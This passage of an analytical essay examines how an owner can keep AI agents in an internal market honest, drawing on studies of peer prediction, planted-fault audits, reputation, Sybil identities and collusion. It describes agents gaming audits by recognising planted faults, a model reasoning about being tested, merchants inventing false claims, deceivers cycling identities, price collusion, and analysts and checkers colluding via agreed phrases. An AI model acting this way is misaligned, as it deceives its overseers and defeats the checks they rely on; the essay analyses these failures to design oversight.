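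Planted faults also measure how good the checker is. If it finds 60 of 100 planted faults, its detection rate on faults of that kind is about 60%, give or take ten percentage points. The owner can measure the false-rejection rate in the same way by mixing in reports known to be correct. The owner needs both rates to set the analyst's stake. If one report in twenty contains a planted fault, it takes 2,000 reports to test the checker on 100 faults. The owner also has to remove every planted fault before anyone relies on the report.

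All of this fails if the checker can recognise planted faults at a glance. It can then spend $0.03 reading each report that contains one and accept the rest unread. With plants in 5% of reports, it saves $28.50 over 1,000 reports. Its measured detection rate is perfect, even though it misses every natural fault. A checker can end up doing this without planning to. If the owner trains or selects checkers for their earnings, and planted faults share some feature that natural ones lack, checkers that react to that feature will earn more.

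Such features may be common, since Xu and Gao's word-counting classifier located nearly all the inserted errors in some systems. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the environment it was being tested in. Neither result concerns a checker paid for finding faults, but together they make it plausible that such a checker could learn to tell a test from a real job.

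The owner can make planted faults harder to recognize by using natural mistakes. For instance, it can give a careless analyst questions with known answers and pass the wrong reports to the checker as ordinary work. It can also compare how often the checker catches planted faults with how often it catches real faults that came to light later. A checker that catches 90% of planted faults and 40% of real ones has probably learned what planted faults look like, although real faults may simply be harder to find.

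### Paying reviewers to agree

When nobody knows the right answer, the market can compare reviewers' judgments with one another. The obvious method is to pay reviewers for agreeing, but this discourages them from reporting unusual findings. If nearly all reports are sound, a reviewer that finds an error should expect the next reviewer to find none, so it earns more by not reporting the error.

Miller and colleagues proposed a way around this, called peer prediction, in *Management Science* in 2005. The market uses one reviewer's report to estimate how likely a second reviewer is to give each possible report. It then pays the first reviewer according to the probability it had estimated for the report the second one actually gave. The reviewers only report what they saw and don't have to calculate anything.

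In the paper's example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A reviewer has a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a bad one. After a bad experience, there is still a 54% chance that the next reviewer has a good one, so a reward for matching the next report would lead the reviewer to lie and report "good". Peer prediction can instead use the reviewer's report to forecast the next one. It then pays the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the next reviewer's actual report. This is always negative, but the market can add a fixed sum to everyone's pay. If the reviewer honestly reports "bad", the forecast is 54% good and 46% bad, and the reviewer's average score is −0.69. If it reports "good", the forecast becomes 71% good and 29% bad, which is too optimistic, and the average score falls to −0.75.

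Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but so is always saying "good" without looking at the product. If both reviewers do this, each scores −0.34, and a reviewer that switched to "bad" would score −0.62. When both are honest, they average −0.63. Reviewers can thus earn more, with less work, by submitting reports that contain no information about the product.

Even in the honest equilibrium, rewarding effort requires swings in pay that are large relative to the cost of the work. When the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer that reads the product scores on average only 0.024 points more than one that always says "good". If reading costs $0.03, each point has to be worth about $1.25 to cover it. A reviewer that says "good" would then receive about $1.13 more when the other reviewer agrees than when it doesn't.

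*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows how to change the payments so that honesty pays better than any other equilibrium, at least in a symmetric setting with two possible signals. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016), Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown object that such results assume each reviewer observes only one signal. A reviewer can also see an essay's length, formatting and grammar without reading it closely. If all reviewers call long essays good, they agree perfectly without having read them. The three researchers prove that no general scheme based only on reviewers' reports can guarantee that honest effort is the most profitable equilibrium, because such a scheme can't distinguish the information it is meant to elicit from these superficial signals. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) still treats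 superficial signals as a potentially strong objection to peer prediction.

Gao and colleagues recommend occasionally comparing reviews with a trusted evaluator's verdicts. A reviewer's pay depends on agreeing with the trusted verdict when there is one, and is a fixed amount otherwise. If the comparisons are frequent enough, reading carefully is a reviewer's best choice whatever the other reviewers do. They also show that this simple scheme needs fewer trusted verdicts than schemes that combine such verdicts with the peer-prediction methods they examined. It can still be expensive when faults are rare. A reviewer that always says "correct" agrees with the truth on 90% of careful reports, so reading carefully raises its agreement by only ten percentage points. With a trusted verdict on one report in five, the bonus for agreement has to exceed $1.50 to cover the $0.03 cost of a check.

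### When the reviewers share a model

Peer prediction assumes that, for work of a given quality, one reviewer's mistakes don't help predict another's. Reviewers built on the same model may break this assumption without intending to collude. They learned from the same data, so a passage that misleads one of them may mislead them all.

Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of wrong reports. Three reviewers would all miss a given wrong report 0.8% of the time if their errors were independent, but 20% of the time if they all missed the same reports. The principal cannot tell from three acceptances whether the reviewers' errors are independent.

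The payments can make this worse. If two copies of a model misread a source in the same way and a reviewer built on another model reads it correctly, the correct reviewer earns less because its report predicts the other two poorly. Like an essay's length, a shared misreading is a signal that reviewers have in common but that has nothing to do with quality. In Diagon, agents from the same model family wrote more similar proposals than agents from different families, which is a small hint that they may also misread work in similar ways. If revealing identities also leads agents to trade within their own family, more buyers will judge work whose errors they are likely to share.

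Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on language models. A small model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after reading another participant's answer. The second participant scores well if its answer made the first answer easier to predict. Nobody needs to know the correct answer. When used as a training signal, peer prediction restored most of the accuracy that a model with 8 billion parameters had lost through training on deceptive answers, although the expert had only 135 million parameters.

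The method was less reliable when deception was common. In one test, the participants were four copies of the same model, some instructed to deceive. Honest answers scored higher when there was one deceiver, but deceptive answers scored higher when there were two or three. A smaller expert still scored honest answers higher with two deceivers, but gave mixed results with three. Because the expert receives only the answers, a majority that unintentionally made the same error could probably mislead it in the same way.

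Subject matter made a large difference too. Qiu and colleagues found that the correlation between participants' average scores and their accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where participants with higher scores tended to be less accurate. A research report that depends on facts from documents may be closer to general knowledge than to mathematics. Using reviewers from several model families would help make their errors more independent, but the owner would still need some questions with known answers to check whether it had.

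## Reputation, false identities and collusion

Every way of judging reports adds a cost for each report judged. An owner can spend less by recording how each agent's past work turned out and giving new work to the agents with the best records. The analyst then has a reason to take care even when nobody will fine it for the current report, because it may lose future jobs if the report is bad.

### When honesty pays

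Let π be an agent's profit on an honest job, g the extra profit from cheating once, and δ the chance that another job follows the current one. Suppose buyers always notice cheating and never hire a cheat again. Honesty then pays when

δ / (1 − δ) × π ≥ g.

The fraction δ / (1 − δ) is the average number of further jobs the agent will get. At the flat fee of $0.25, the analyst makes $0.05 on a careful job and saves $0.15 by being careless, so it has to expect at least three more jobs for careful work to be worthwhile.

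In practice, the principal notices wrong reports rather than carelessness, and even careful analysts write some wrong reports. Suppose it stops hiring an analyst after the first report it finds to be wrong. If it finds every wrong report, care raises the analyst's chance of keeping its place from 50% to 90%. Care is therefore worthwhile if the place is worth at least $0.15 / 0.4 = $0.375 in future profit. This equals the smallest stake in a contract with a perfect checker, but it no longer has to come out of the pay for the current job. The table shows how many further jobs the analyst must expect, at different fees, for care to be worthwhile.

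| Flat fee | Profit on a careful job | Further jobs needed if the principal finds every wrong report | Further jobs needed if it finds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | $0.05 | 30 | 60 |
| $0.30 | $0.10 | 6 | 12 |
| $0.35 | $0.15 | 3.3 | 6.7 |

Reputation can make up for a weak checker. When the checker misses half of the wrong reports, a contract that pays only for accepted work costs $0.71 per report on average and leaves the principal with a small loss. A flat fee of $0.35 leaves the principal with a profit of $0.35 per report, as long as the analyst expects about seven more jobs.

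The threat of losing future jobs works only if those jobs are profitable. When two equally careful analysts compete in a second-price auction, the winner makes no profit, so it loses nothing if the principal drops it. Strong price competition saves the principal money but also makes a good record worthless to the analyst.

A record built on small jobs also gives little protection on large ones. An analyst that expects 30 more jobs at a profit of $0.05 each has $1.50 in future profit to lose. On a report 20 times the usual size, it would save $3.00 by being careless.

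An agent that knows it is doing its last job has no future profit at risk. Erlei and Meub explain that in a market with a known final round, buyers expect cheating in that round whatever a seller's record, so the seller gains nothing by protecting its record in the round before. The same reasoning then applies to every earlier round. An analyst that knows a new model will replace it on Friday faces the same incentives. The owner can keep the date secret, so that there is always some chance of another job, or require a deposit for the final reports.

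Language models may not reason this far ahead. In the 16-round markets that Erlei and Meub ran with GPT-5.1, sellers with no stated goal undertreated about six percentage points less often when buyers could recognise them. Sellers told to pursue their own income hardly changed their behaviour. Total income rose with reputation in the first case and fell in the second, but it depended heavily on how many big problems happened to come up. Each buyer also knew only its own experience with a seller, so sellers had less to lose than they would have if all buyers had shared a record.

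### Ratings built from complaints

Complaints are a cheap source for a shared record, but buyers miss some bad work and complain about some good work. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a rating for a platform that sees nothing else. A seller's rating r lies between 0 and 1 and recovers a little in each round. The platform then subtracts a penalty:

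penalty = c × (1 + λ × r) × max(0, D − τ).

D is the seller's complaint rate, and τ is the rate the platform tolerates, because honest sellers get some complaints too. The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. The term with λ makes the penalty harsher for sellers with high ratings, on the assumption that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less and so complain less often when misled. In the experiment, τ was about 7.5% and λ about 3.6, so for the same excess over τ, a seller with a perfect rating lost 4.6 times as much as one with a rating of zero.

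Yang and colleagues tested the rule in simulated markets, each with 30 merchants that wrote listings for products from real catalogues. Honest merchants kept all of their sales under the rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty, 96% under three standard rating methods, and 89% under the same rule without its tolerated rate. The rule also did best on a combined measure of harm to buyers and honest merchants. However, the simulated complaints followed the same formula they had used to design the rule, so real complaints would be a harder test.

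The penalty did little to change the merchants' behaviour. The study's four models, all now old, invented product features even when their prompt told them to be honest, and 63–80% of the claims they added under competitive pressure were false. Lower ratings and lost sales alone barely reduced that share. It was still near 50% when the prompt explained the rule in every round.

The intervention that worked was a short note to the merchant after each fall in its rating, saying that its last change to the listing was hurting the rating and that it should undo the change. When the note stayed in the merchant's memory, false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open models and by 17 and 34 points in the two closed ones. Without the memory, merchants went back to inventing features once their ratings recovered. Yang and colleagues interpret the improvement as self-interest rather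 than obedience, since the note never mentions honesty. But the note does tell the merchant what to do, and the placebo note did not, so obedience remains a plausible explanation. An owner may not care which explanation is right, because it can write such notes for its own agents.

Tolerating some complaints gives sellers room to cheat. In the report example, suppose writers complain about half of wrong reports and 5% of correct ones. A careful analyst then gets complaints on 9.5% of its jobs and a careless one on 27.5%. If the owner tolerates 14%, an analyst can be careless on a quarter of its jobs without a penalty. Yang and colleagues told merchants to exploit the tolerance in this way, but the merchants had to guess the limit from changes in their own rating. They misjudged it, invented far too much and lost their ratings. An agent trained on thousands of jobs might find the limit.

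The owner also has to choose the tolerated complaint rate. Yang and colleagues estimate it from the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works if enough sellers are honest. If all the analysts have become careless, even the best of them gets complaints on about 27.5% of its jobs, and the owner would treat that rate as normal.

### Sellers with several names

A bad rating deters cheating only if the agent has to keep it. Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, studied a market where a deceiver could discard bad ratings. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. A single deceiver secretly ran none, three, six or nine of the sellers, which are called Sybil identities. All of its cars were in poor condition, but it advertised them as better. Each buyer saw up to five listings per round, with the sellers' ratings, and voted on the seller after a purchase. A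 rating was the share of positive votes among the last ten. When one of the deceiver's ratings fell below 0.3, the deceiver replaced that seller name with a new one rated 0.8.

The deceiver's share of revenue was below 5% with three false sellers and between 10% and 17% with nine, depending on which model the buyers used. Nine sellers were three-quarters of the market, so a share that low means the buyers avoided most of the bad cars. They did so partly by buying less. Bids fell from about ten per round with three false sellers to six with nine, which hurts honest sellers too.

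Honest sellers had nearly perfect ratings, while the deceiver's false sellers averaged 0.4 to 0.5, but buyers did not use this gap systematically. When the deceiver ran six sellers, prompting buyers to weigh price, description and rating together cut its revenue share by roughly 30%. The prompt could not eliminate the problem, because the deceiver could switch to a new name, which starts with a better rating than its used ones.

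If an agent can start again under a new name, cheating never costs it more than the new name does. In the report example with a perfect checker, a new identity would have to cost the analyst at least $0.375 to deter cheating, either as an entry fee or as profit lost while it builds a record. Honest newcomers would have to pay this too. The experiment with faster replacement in Diagon suggests that a market performs worse when many of its agents have no record.

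False names can help an agent earn more, as well as escape a bad rating. In a second-price auction, an analyst with no rivals can bid $0.28 under one name and $0.99 under another, then collect $0.99 for a correct report. A party that runs several reviewers can have them all agree and collect peer-prediction rewards without reading anything.

### Buyers that take the first offer

Records also don't help a buyer that accepts an offer before comparing several. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents search for a restaurant or contractor, exchange messages with businesses and accept one of the proposals they receive. The agents chose the first proposal to arrive 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first. GPT-4.1 compared the most, but when hiring contractors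 it still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time.

An agent loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers, so these rates don't measure how much customers lost. But they show that a business gains more from answering quickly than from improving its offer. In the report example, an analyst could win jobs by bidding before it had read the sources.

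The order of a list mattered much less than the order of arrival. When three identical businesses appeared together in search results, the stronger models chose each about equally often, while the small Qwen3-4B picked the third in 57% of restaurant searches. Later tests of list order give mixed results. In *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), 28 models chose between hotels shown side by side. Five small models picked the first option at least 88% of the time whatever the hotels were like, and the other 23 responded to the hotels' features. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also reports that position had little effect on most models. But in *Advertising to Agents* (2026), where models chose between two software tools with neutral descriptions, the OpenAI models and DeepSeek picked the first tool 80–97% of the time, and Claude picked it 21% of the time.

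The closest evidence on whether newer models still settle too early comes from web search rather than a market. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) put documents supporting a wrong answer either before or after those supporting the right one. Nine of ten models gave the wrong answer more often when the documents supporting it came first, by 8 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, order had a detectable effect on only one. Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer after opening the document that supported the right one, but it often didn't open it. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always opened that document but still gave the wrong answer 69% of the time. So what they see first can still sway recent models when they gather information step by step.

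An internal market can avoid much of this by collecting sealed bids until a deadline and then showing them all at once in random order. It should also keep the list short. In Bansal and colleagues' restaurant market, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Reputation may therefore be useful for choosing the few bidders that a buyer sees.

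Ratings should come from the market's own records, not from the sellers' descriptions. Bansal and colleagues added false awards and reviews to some sellers' descriptions. Weaker models bought more from those sellers, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

### Bidders that stop competing

Even a buyer that compares every bid gets a poor price if the bidders have stopped competing. Suppose the only two analysts are both careful. Competition would keep the price at $0.28, but they take turns winning at $0.50, and each makes $0.20 on every job it wins. In a first-price auction, the analyst whose turn it isn't could bid $0.49 and take the job. It would make almost $0.20 on that job, but the other would then go back to competing and neither would make a profit again. Waiting for its turn is more profitable if δ, the chance of a further job, is at least 62%. With five analysts taking turns,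 δ has to be at least 86%.

A second-price auction removes this temptation. The analyst whose turn it is bids $0.28, the other bids $0.98, and the winner receives $0.98. To take the job, the other would have to bid below $0.28, and would then receive only $0.28 and make no profit. A bid-rigging agreement can therefore be stable in a single auction, without any threat of future competition.

In a first-price auction, bid rigging, like reputation, depends on agents expecting a long future. An owner that keeps its agents longer so that they value their records also makes it easier for them to keep prices high.

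When one owner runs all the agents, a rigged price by itself only redistributes credits. Taking turns to win tasks does more damage because the winner may not be the agent that suits the task. In the earlier example of a strong and a weak agent, alternating would cut the average gain per task from $0.69 to $0.40.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer showed in 2024 that language models can keep prices high without an agreement. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that they claimed to be the first to study this experimentally. Earlier pricing programs, which learned by trial and error, could also do this but needed long training. Keppo, Li and colleagues report in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) that prices in the experiments by Fish and colleagues stayed above the competitive level under different prompts, although how far above depended on the wording.

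Keppo and colleagues tested whether this still holds when the sellers differ. Their agents, based on the open model DeepSeek-R1, set prices repeatedly and saw their own sales and profits. The prompt made an agent patient or short-sighted by specifying the period over which it should maximise its profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
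| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One patient, one trial-and-error program | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Two copies of one patient model thus kept prices well above the competitive level. Using models of different sizes did not lower prices, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. None of these pairings includes language models from different developers, so the table doesn't show whether a mix of model families would compete harder. Adding sellers did lower prices, but only from the fourth seller onwards.

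The agents in *Agent Bazaar* had the opposite problem in a second market, where five firms sold the same product. With Gemini 3 Flash, competition pushed prices below cost and 87% of firms went bankrupt. With GPT-5.4, 67% went bankrupt, and final prices averaged about three and a half times the unit cost because the survivors had little competition left. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, no firm failed and prices settled at about twice the unit cost. An owner can't know whether its agents will collude or compete without testing the model it uses.

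Private messages between bidders make collusion more likely. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers colluded more when they could write to each other, and that GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The colluding sellers often made less profit overall. But blocking messages may not prevent collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which firms run by language models divided several products between them without communicating. Such a division is hard to recognise in an internal market, where one retriever may handle patents and another court records simply because each is better at that work. The owner could ask each retriever to do a few jobs in the other's field and compare the costs with the prices they usually charge.

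The owner can also keep losing bids secret, since agents with less information about rivals' prices colluded less. It can enter its own analyst as a bidder, which limits collusion just as it limits bid shading. It can also tell its agents not to collude; GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction in a further test by Keppo and colleagues. Making agents short-sighted would stop them from sustaining high prices, but it would also remove their incentive to protect their reputations.

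### Workers and checkers on the same side

A worker and its checker can also collude at the owner's expense. In the auction example, a rejected report costs the analyst the $0.28 price plus a $0.50 penalty, or $0.78 in total. If the checker earns $0.30 for each fault it finds, both gain when the analyst pays the checker between $0.30 and $0.78 to accept a wrong report. To prevent this, the checker would have to lose at least $0.78 by staying silent.

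The owner could pay the checker $0.78 for each real fault, the amount the owner saves and collects by rejecting a report. But a checker that rejected every report unread would then earn about $0.08 per report, so the penalty for a false alarm would have to rise from about $0.03 to $0.09. The checker could also threaten to reject a correct report unless the analyst paid it.

An analyst and a checker can collude even when faults are planted in some reports. The analyst marks its own reports, perhaps with an agreed phrase, and the checker accepts those unread but reads all the others, so it still finds the planted faults. Anonymous, standardised deliveries, which also reduce bias in model judges, make this harder, as do assigning checkers at random and forbidding credit transfers between analysts and checkers. Each agent should also keep to one role, because agents that alternate between them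 can still exchange lenient checks.

It is less clear whether a checker is more lenient towards work by its own model. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined experiments in which older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, chose between texts, and found no detectable preference for a model's own writing over that of other models. But choosing an appealing text is different from checking it for errors, and agents in Diagon did favour their own model family when they could see which agents belonged to it.

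### One owner, many copies

An owner that issues every identity can eliminate false names, so no agent can register twice, bid against itself or return with a clean record after a run of bad work. The owner can also make copies inherit their parent's record and liabilities, so an agent that became rich by cheating cannot pass its methods to a copy that buyers have no reason to distrust.

The owner still has to decide what counts as the same agent. If a developer updates the model behind an agent, the old record describes an agent that no longer exists, and a change to the prompt or tools can have the same effect. A record should therefore belong to a particular combination of model, prompt and tools, and be at least partly reset when one of them changes.

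Ten copies of one model look like ten competitors, but they are likely to respond to the same situation in the same way, including by keeping prices high. If every agent in the market is a copy of the same careless model, buyers have no careful agent to hire instead and no good record to compare with the copies' records.

The owner can learn about quality faster from copies because it can combine their results. If ten copies complete 20 jobs each, the owner has 200 observations of the same model and prompt. But a shared rating weakens each copy's incentive to take care. A wrong report by one copy lowers the ten copies' shared rating only a tenth as much as it would lower an individual rating, and the other nine bear most of the loss. If the owner trains or selects copies for their individual earnings, carelessness can spread even though it harms them all. The owner can use the shared rating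 to decide which kind of agent to hire, but it has to fine the copy that did the work.

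## Markets compared with a central orchestrator

An owner that issues every identity and keeps every record has much of what it needs to assign the work itself, so it could replace the market with an orchestrator. The online essay *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?* suggests that this would avoid the "unbearable transaction costs" that many traders may face, but would require a single planner to know more than it can.

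### The best case for each side

An orchestrator has to understand a task before any agent can start on it. In *Why Coase needs Hayek*, on the blog Strange Loop Canon, Krishnan points out that a central model must know what the subtasks are and how to combine the results. If it gets either wrong, competent agents can still produce a poor answer. Qi and colleagues add that because everything passes through the orchestrator, it can slow or stop the whole system, and that it has more agents to track as the system grows. A market needs no central plan. If the owner adds a retriever that can search patents, the retriever can bid on patent questions at once, without anyone describing its abilities to a planner.

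The orchestrator's first advantage is that it saves the cost of bidding. In the report example, three candidates for each of three jobs spend a total of $0.09 preparing bids. Knowing which questions are easy and which are hard is worth $0.075. If the agents know nothing else that the owner doesn't, auctioning every job loses money even when all the bids are honest. Auctioning only the analysis costs $0.03 and could still pay.

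Haggling can be less efficient than sealed bids. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer knew the likely demand for a product and the seller did not. The models reached a deal in 98.9% of them and, before counting losses from delay, captured 95.4% of the possible surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for theoretically ideal bargainers, and the delay destroyed 21–34% of the surplus. That loss depends on how impatient the parties are. Two agents in one system may finish a round in seconds, so the main cost of each round is probably the tokens.

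An orchestrator also sees the whole task and can run several steps in parallel, which the chain of auctions built by Gemp and colleagues cannot do. It can inspect work without requiring stakes or deposits to keep workers honest, because a worker that earns nothing when its report is accepted has no reason to make a careless report look better. This advantage disappears if acceptance affects the worker in other ways. If the owner trains or replaces workers according to what the orchestrator accepts, they have the same reason to deceive it as an analyst paid on acceptance.

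### Auctions against a single controller

Gemp and colleagues compared their first-price auctions with a controller, a single model that alternates between reasoning and calling tools. The auctions and the controller had the same step limit and search tools.

One of the tests, News Market, uses 1,000 invented corporate and scientific scandals, so that no model could answer from memory. Each scandal comes with four documents, held by four kinds of publisher. A question might name only a critic's social media account and ask for a figure from a technical study. The critic's post names a chief executive, a news story connects the executive to the company and the study, and the study contains the figure. In the market, two agents for each kind of publisher compete to search its documents, and a sales agent writes the answer.

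The other test used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two of ten paragraphs. Ten agents each saw one paragraph, and three more competed to answer. The controller saw all ten titles and chose which paragraphs to read.

| System | News Market: correct | Cost per task | HotpotQA: correct | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, mirror descent bidding | 73.4% | 0.102¢ | 85.0% | 0.344¢ |
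| Auction, PPO bidding | 40.0% | 0.053¢ | 58.0% | 0.292¢ |
| Controller, same small model | 48.4% | 0.035¢ | 84.8% | 0.042¢ |
| Controller, larger model | 78.8% | 1.060¢ | 91.2% | 1.677¢ |

On News Market, the better auction achieved most of the larger model's advantage at a tenth of its cost. On HotpotQA, it only matched the controller that used the same small model, and cost eight times as much. With PPO bidding, the auction did worse than that controller on both tests. An owner who can't tell in advance which bidding method will work risks choosing a bad one by using an auction, but not by using the controller.

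The assessor, the central part of the market that rates the agents at each step, accounted for about 47% of the market's cost on News Market and 94% on HotpotQA. The trading agents cost only 0.019¢ per question on HotpotQA, less than half as much as the small controller. A cheaper assessor could therefore change the comparison considerably.

It is hard to say how much of the 25-point lead on News Market came from the auction. The controller had only its instructions, whereas the bidding networks had learned from earlier tasks, and the 73.4% is their success rate over the last 100 tasks. The assessor's instructions also contained a good deal of planning. It was supposed to rate the sales agent 0 or 1 out of 10 until the other agents had collected the necessary facts, and to rate publishers that had the missing facts highly. The published baselines don't include an orchestrator that calls the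 highest-rated agent, which would use the same knowledge without bidding.

A third test, on competition mathematics problems from Omni-MATH, comes closer to comparing two ways of making the same decision. The auction determined whether to improve a solution or submit it, and a prompted orchestrator made the same choice after reading the reviewer's feedback. The auction got 74.8% of problems right with 0.28 improvements per problem, and the orchestrator got 72.6% with 0.24. Both beat a rule of always making two improvements, which got 71.8%. The auction's lead over the orchestrator is statistically significant, but training may explain it, because Gemp and colleagues trained the network that set the auction's values and only prompted the orchestrator. The count of improvements also leaves out the computation the assessor used.

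### Economy of Minds against single agents

Qi and colleagues report results for Economy of Minds in five fields. They compare it mostly with single agents and with systems that improve over time without a market. These systems include GEA, which evolves a group of agents that share experience, and OpenEvolve, which evolves computer programs.

| Test | Economy of Minds | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
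| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0% best run, 43.9% mean | 51.9%, single agent |
| MATH, Gemma 2 9B | 45.1% | 44.3%, single agent |
| Company filings | 60.0% | 45.0%, single agent; 50.0%, GEA |
| Scientific research questions | 20.0% best run, 8.5% mean | 5.0% best run, 1.8% mean, GEA |
| Chip efficiency (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1, single agent |
| Data-transfer cost (lower is better) | 657 best run, 673 mean | 930, OpenEvolve |

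The first row is misleading without the mean. The market's best run beat the single model's published score by about five points, but its average run fell eight points short. The market started with a handicap, because each agent could write only about 128 tokens at a time and the initial population solved just 15.9% of the problems. Still, an owner who can do only one training run should expect the average result.

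On company filings, the ten-point lead over GEA is a difference of only two test questions. Even the version without an auction beat the single agent on average. The data-transfer result is more convincing, since even the average run cost 28% less than OpenEvolve's result. Repeatedly sampling from several agents without any selection never brought the cost below 999.

Qi and colleagues also added a generalist with access to every tool to the company-filings market. It multiplied briefly and then shrank back to one agent, while some specialists grew to between five and eight agents. The generalist's prompt had accumulated broad instructions, whereas the specialists had developed precise rules for their own tools. This suggests a market can preserve a division of labour that nobody planned. But none of the baselines is an orchestrator that directs the same specialists.

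The comparisons also don't give both sides equal computing budgets. John (2026), in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, reports that the team plans equal-budget comparisons of a larger group of agents with a stronger model and with a single model that gets more computation per problem.

*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) has since made one such comparison, with equal computing for training. Its method changes the models instead of their prompts. Three agents each bid a number between 0 and 1. The highest bidder acts, then passes that fraction of the resulting reward back to the agent that acted before it. If the analyst acts after the retriever, bids 0.6 and its work leads to a reward of $1.00, it passes $0.60 back to the retriever and learns from the remaining $0.40.

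On new test cases, the market scored 41.5 at making an iron pickaxe in the game Minecraft, while a single trained agent scored 20.3. The market scored 1.23 at guiding a robot along a described route, compared with the agent's 0.52, and answered 21% of research questions correctly, compared with the agent's 9%.

Two further tests help identify the source of the gain. When the three Minecraft agents took turns in a fixed order throughout training, they scored only about 15. When they still bid for turns but random numbers, rather than their bids, determined how the reward was divided, they scored about 31 instead of 42. The second test is better evidence than the earlier experiments that payment along the chain contributes to the gain, because it changed only the payments.

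These agents, however, learn to bid high when their turn helps the team, even if a different bid would earn them more. During training, the system returns to a point where two agents bid to act, lets the runner-up act instead, and reinforces whichever bid led to the higher total reward. This removes much of the incentive to overclaim, but it requires a central trainer that can replay the task and score both versions reliably.

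Xu and colleagues also tested the claim that a system without a central agent copes better with failures. When agents were unavailable 90% of the time, a group of 12 scored about 33 in Minecraft, while a group of three scored 19. Spare copies could also protect an orchestrator, so the result is stronger evidence for redundancy than for bidding.

### Markets against routers and hubs

Fradkin and Krishnan have made the most direct comparison between bidding and central assignment. In their live trial, six models bid for 50 software tasks by naming a price and a chance of success. The operator used a formula to score each bid:

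score = p × (value − price) − (1 − p) × penalty − expected cost.

Here p is the bidder's own estimate of its chance of success. The highest-scoring bidder submitted one solution and could not run any tests first. If the solution failed, a different model could make a second attempt.

| System | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Market, first run | 29 |
| Market, second run | 23 |
| Market, bidders shown their own record | 28 |
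| Central router | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, two attempts | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with better tools | 37 |

In its first run, the market solved five more tasks than GPT-5.2. It solved eleven tasks that GPT-5.2 failed and failed six that GPT-5.2 solved, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market also used about 10% more tokens per solved task, partly because several models had to read each task before bidding.

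Fradkin and Krishnan then replaced the auction with a router, a single call to GPT-5.2-pro that assigned the tasks based on their descriptions, the expected costs and summaries of each worker's reputation. The router solved 27 tasks, while the market solved 23 in a rerun under the same conditions. The market did worse mainly because Gemini bid aggressively and won tasks that it then failed. They concluded that the market's earlier lead came mostly from having several models to choose from. The router's four-task lead is also weak evidence, since two runs of the same market differed by six tasks.

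The tools mattered more than how tasks were assigned. GPT-5.2 solved 37 tasks when it could run tests and revise its work. In another setup, with twice the time limit, it solved 35 but used 321 million tokens, about 55 times as many as the market used.

Krishnan's later experiment on Strange Loop Canon is smaller but covers more kinds of work. It compared three systems on five coding, five reasoning and five synthesis tasks. The first was a strong model working alone. The second was a hub that split each task among three workers, criticised the combined answer and revised it. The third was a market in which three models bid, a judge assessed the winner's answer, and another model could try if the winner failed.

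| System | Average score out of 10 | Total cost | Reasoning tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 7.2 | $1.69 | 5.1 |
| Hub with three workers | 6.7 | $5.33 | 5.2 |
| Market | 7.2 | $1.34 | 7.1 |

The market was cheapest and tied for the best average score, but its lead on reasoning may come from a single probability problem that only the market answered correctly. With five reasoning tasks, raising one score from 0 to 10 raises the average by two points, which is the market's entire lead on reasoning. On the other ten tasks, the averages imply scores of about 8.3 for the strong model, 7.5 for the hub and 7.3 for the market.

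The strong model did best on the coding tasks, winning two of the five outright. Krishnan's explanation is that coding benefits from one continuous line of thought, because every part of a program has to fit the same design. The hub won one task, which divided naturally into separate cleaning jobs. The market also won one, but in four of its 15 coding runs no agent took the job.

Krishnan attributes much of the market's success to retries. An orchestrator can also retry without bidding, by handing a failed task to another model, but in both cases somebody has to recognise the failure. In the report example, suppose the owner repeats the whole chain once whenever the checker rejects a careful report, and then uses the second report without checking it. Suppose also, as in the table, that a second attempt is always 90% likely to succeed and that checking is free.

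| Checker | Final report correct | Average cost | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 90% | $0.40 | $0.50 |
| Catches every wrong report, rejects no correct ones | 99% | $0.44 | $0.55 |
| Catches half of wrong reports, rejects no correct ones | 94.5% | $0.42 | $0.525 |
| Catches half of wrong reports, rejects 20% of correct ones | 92.7% | $0.49 | $0.435 |

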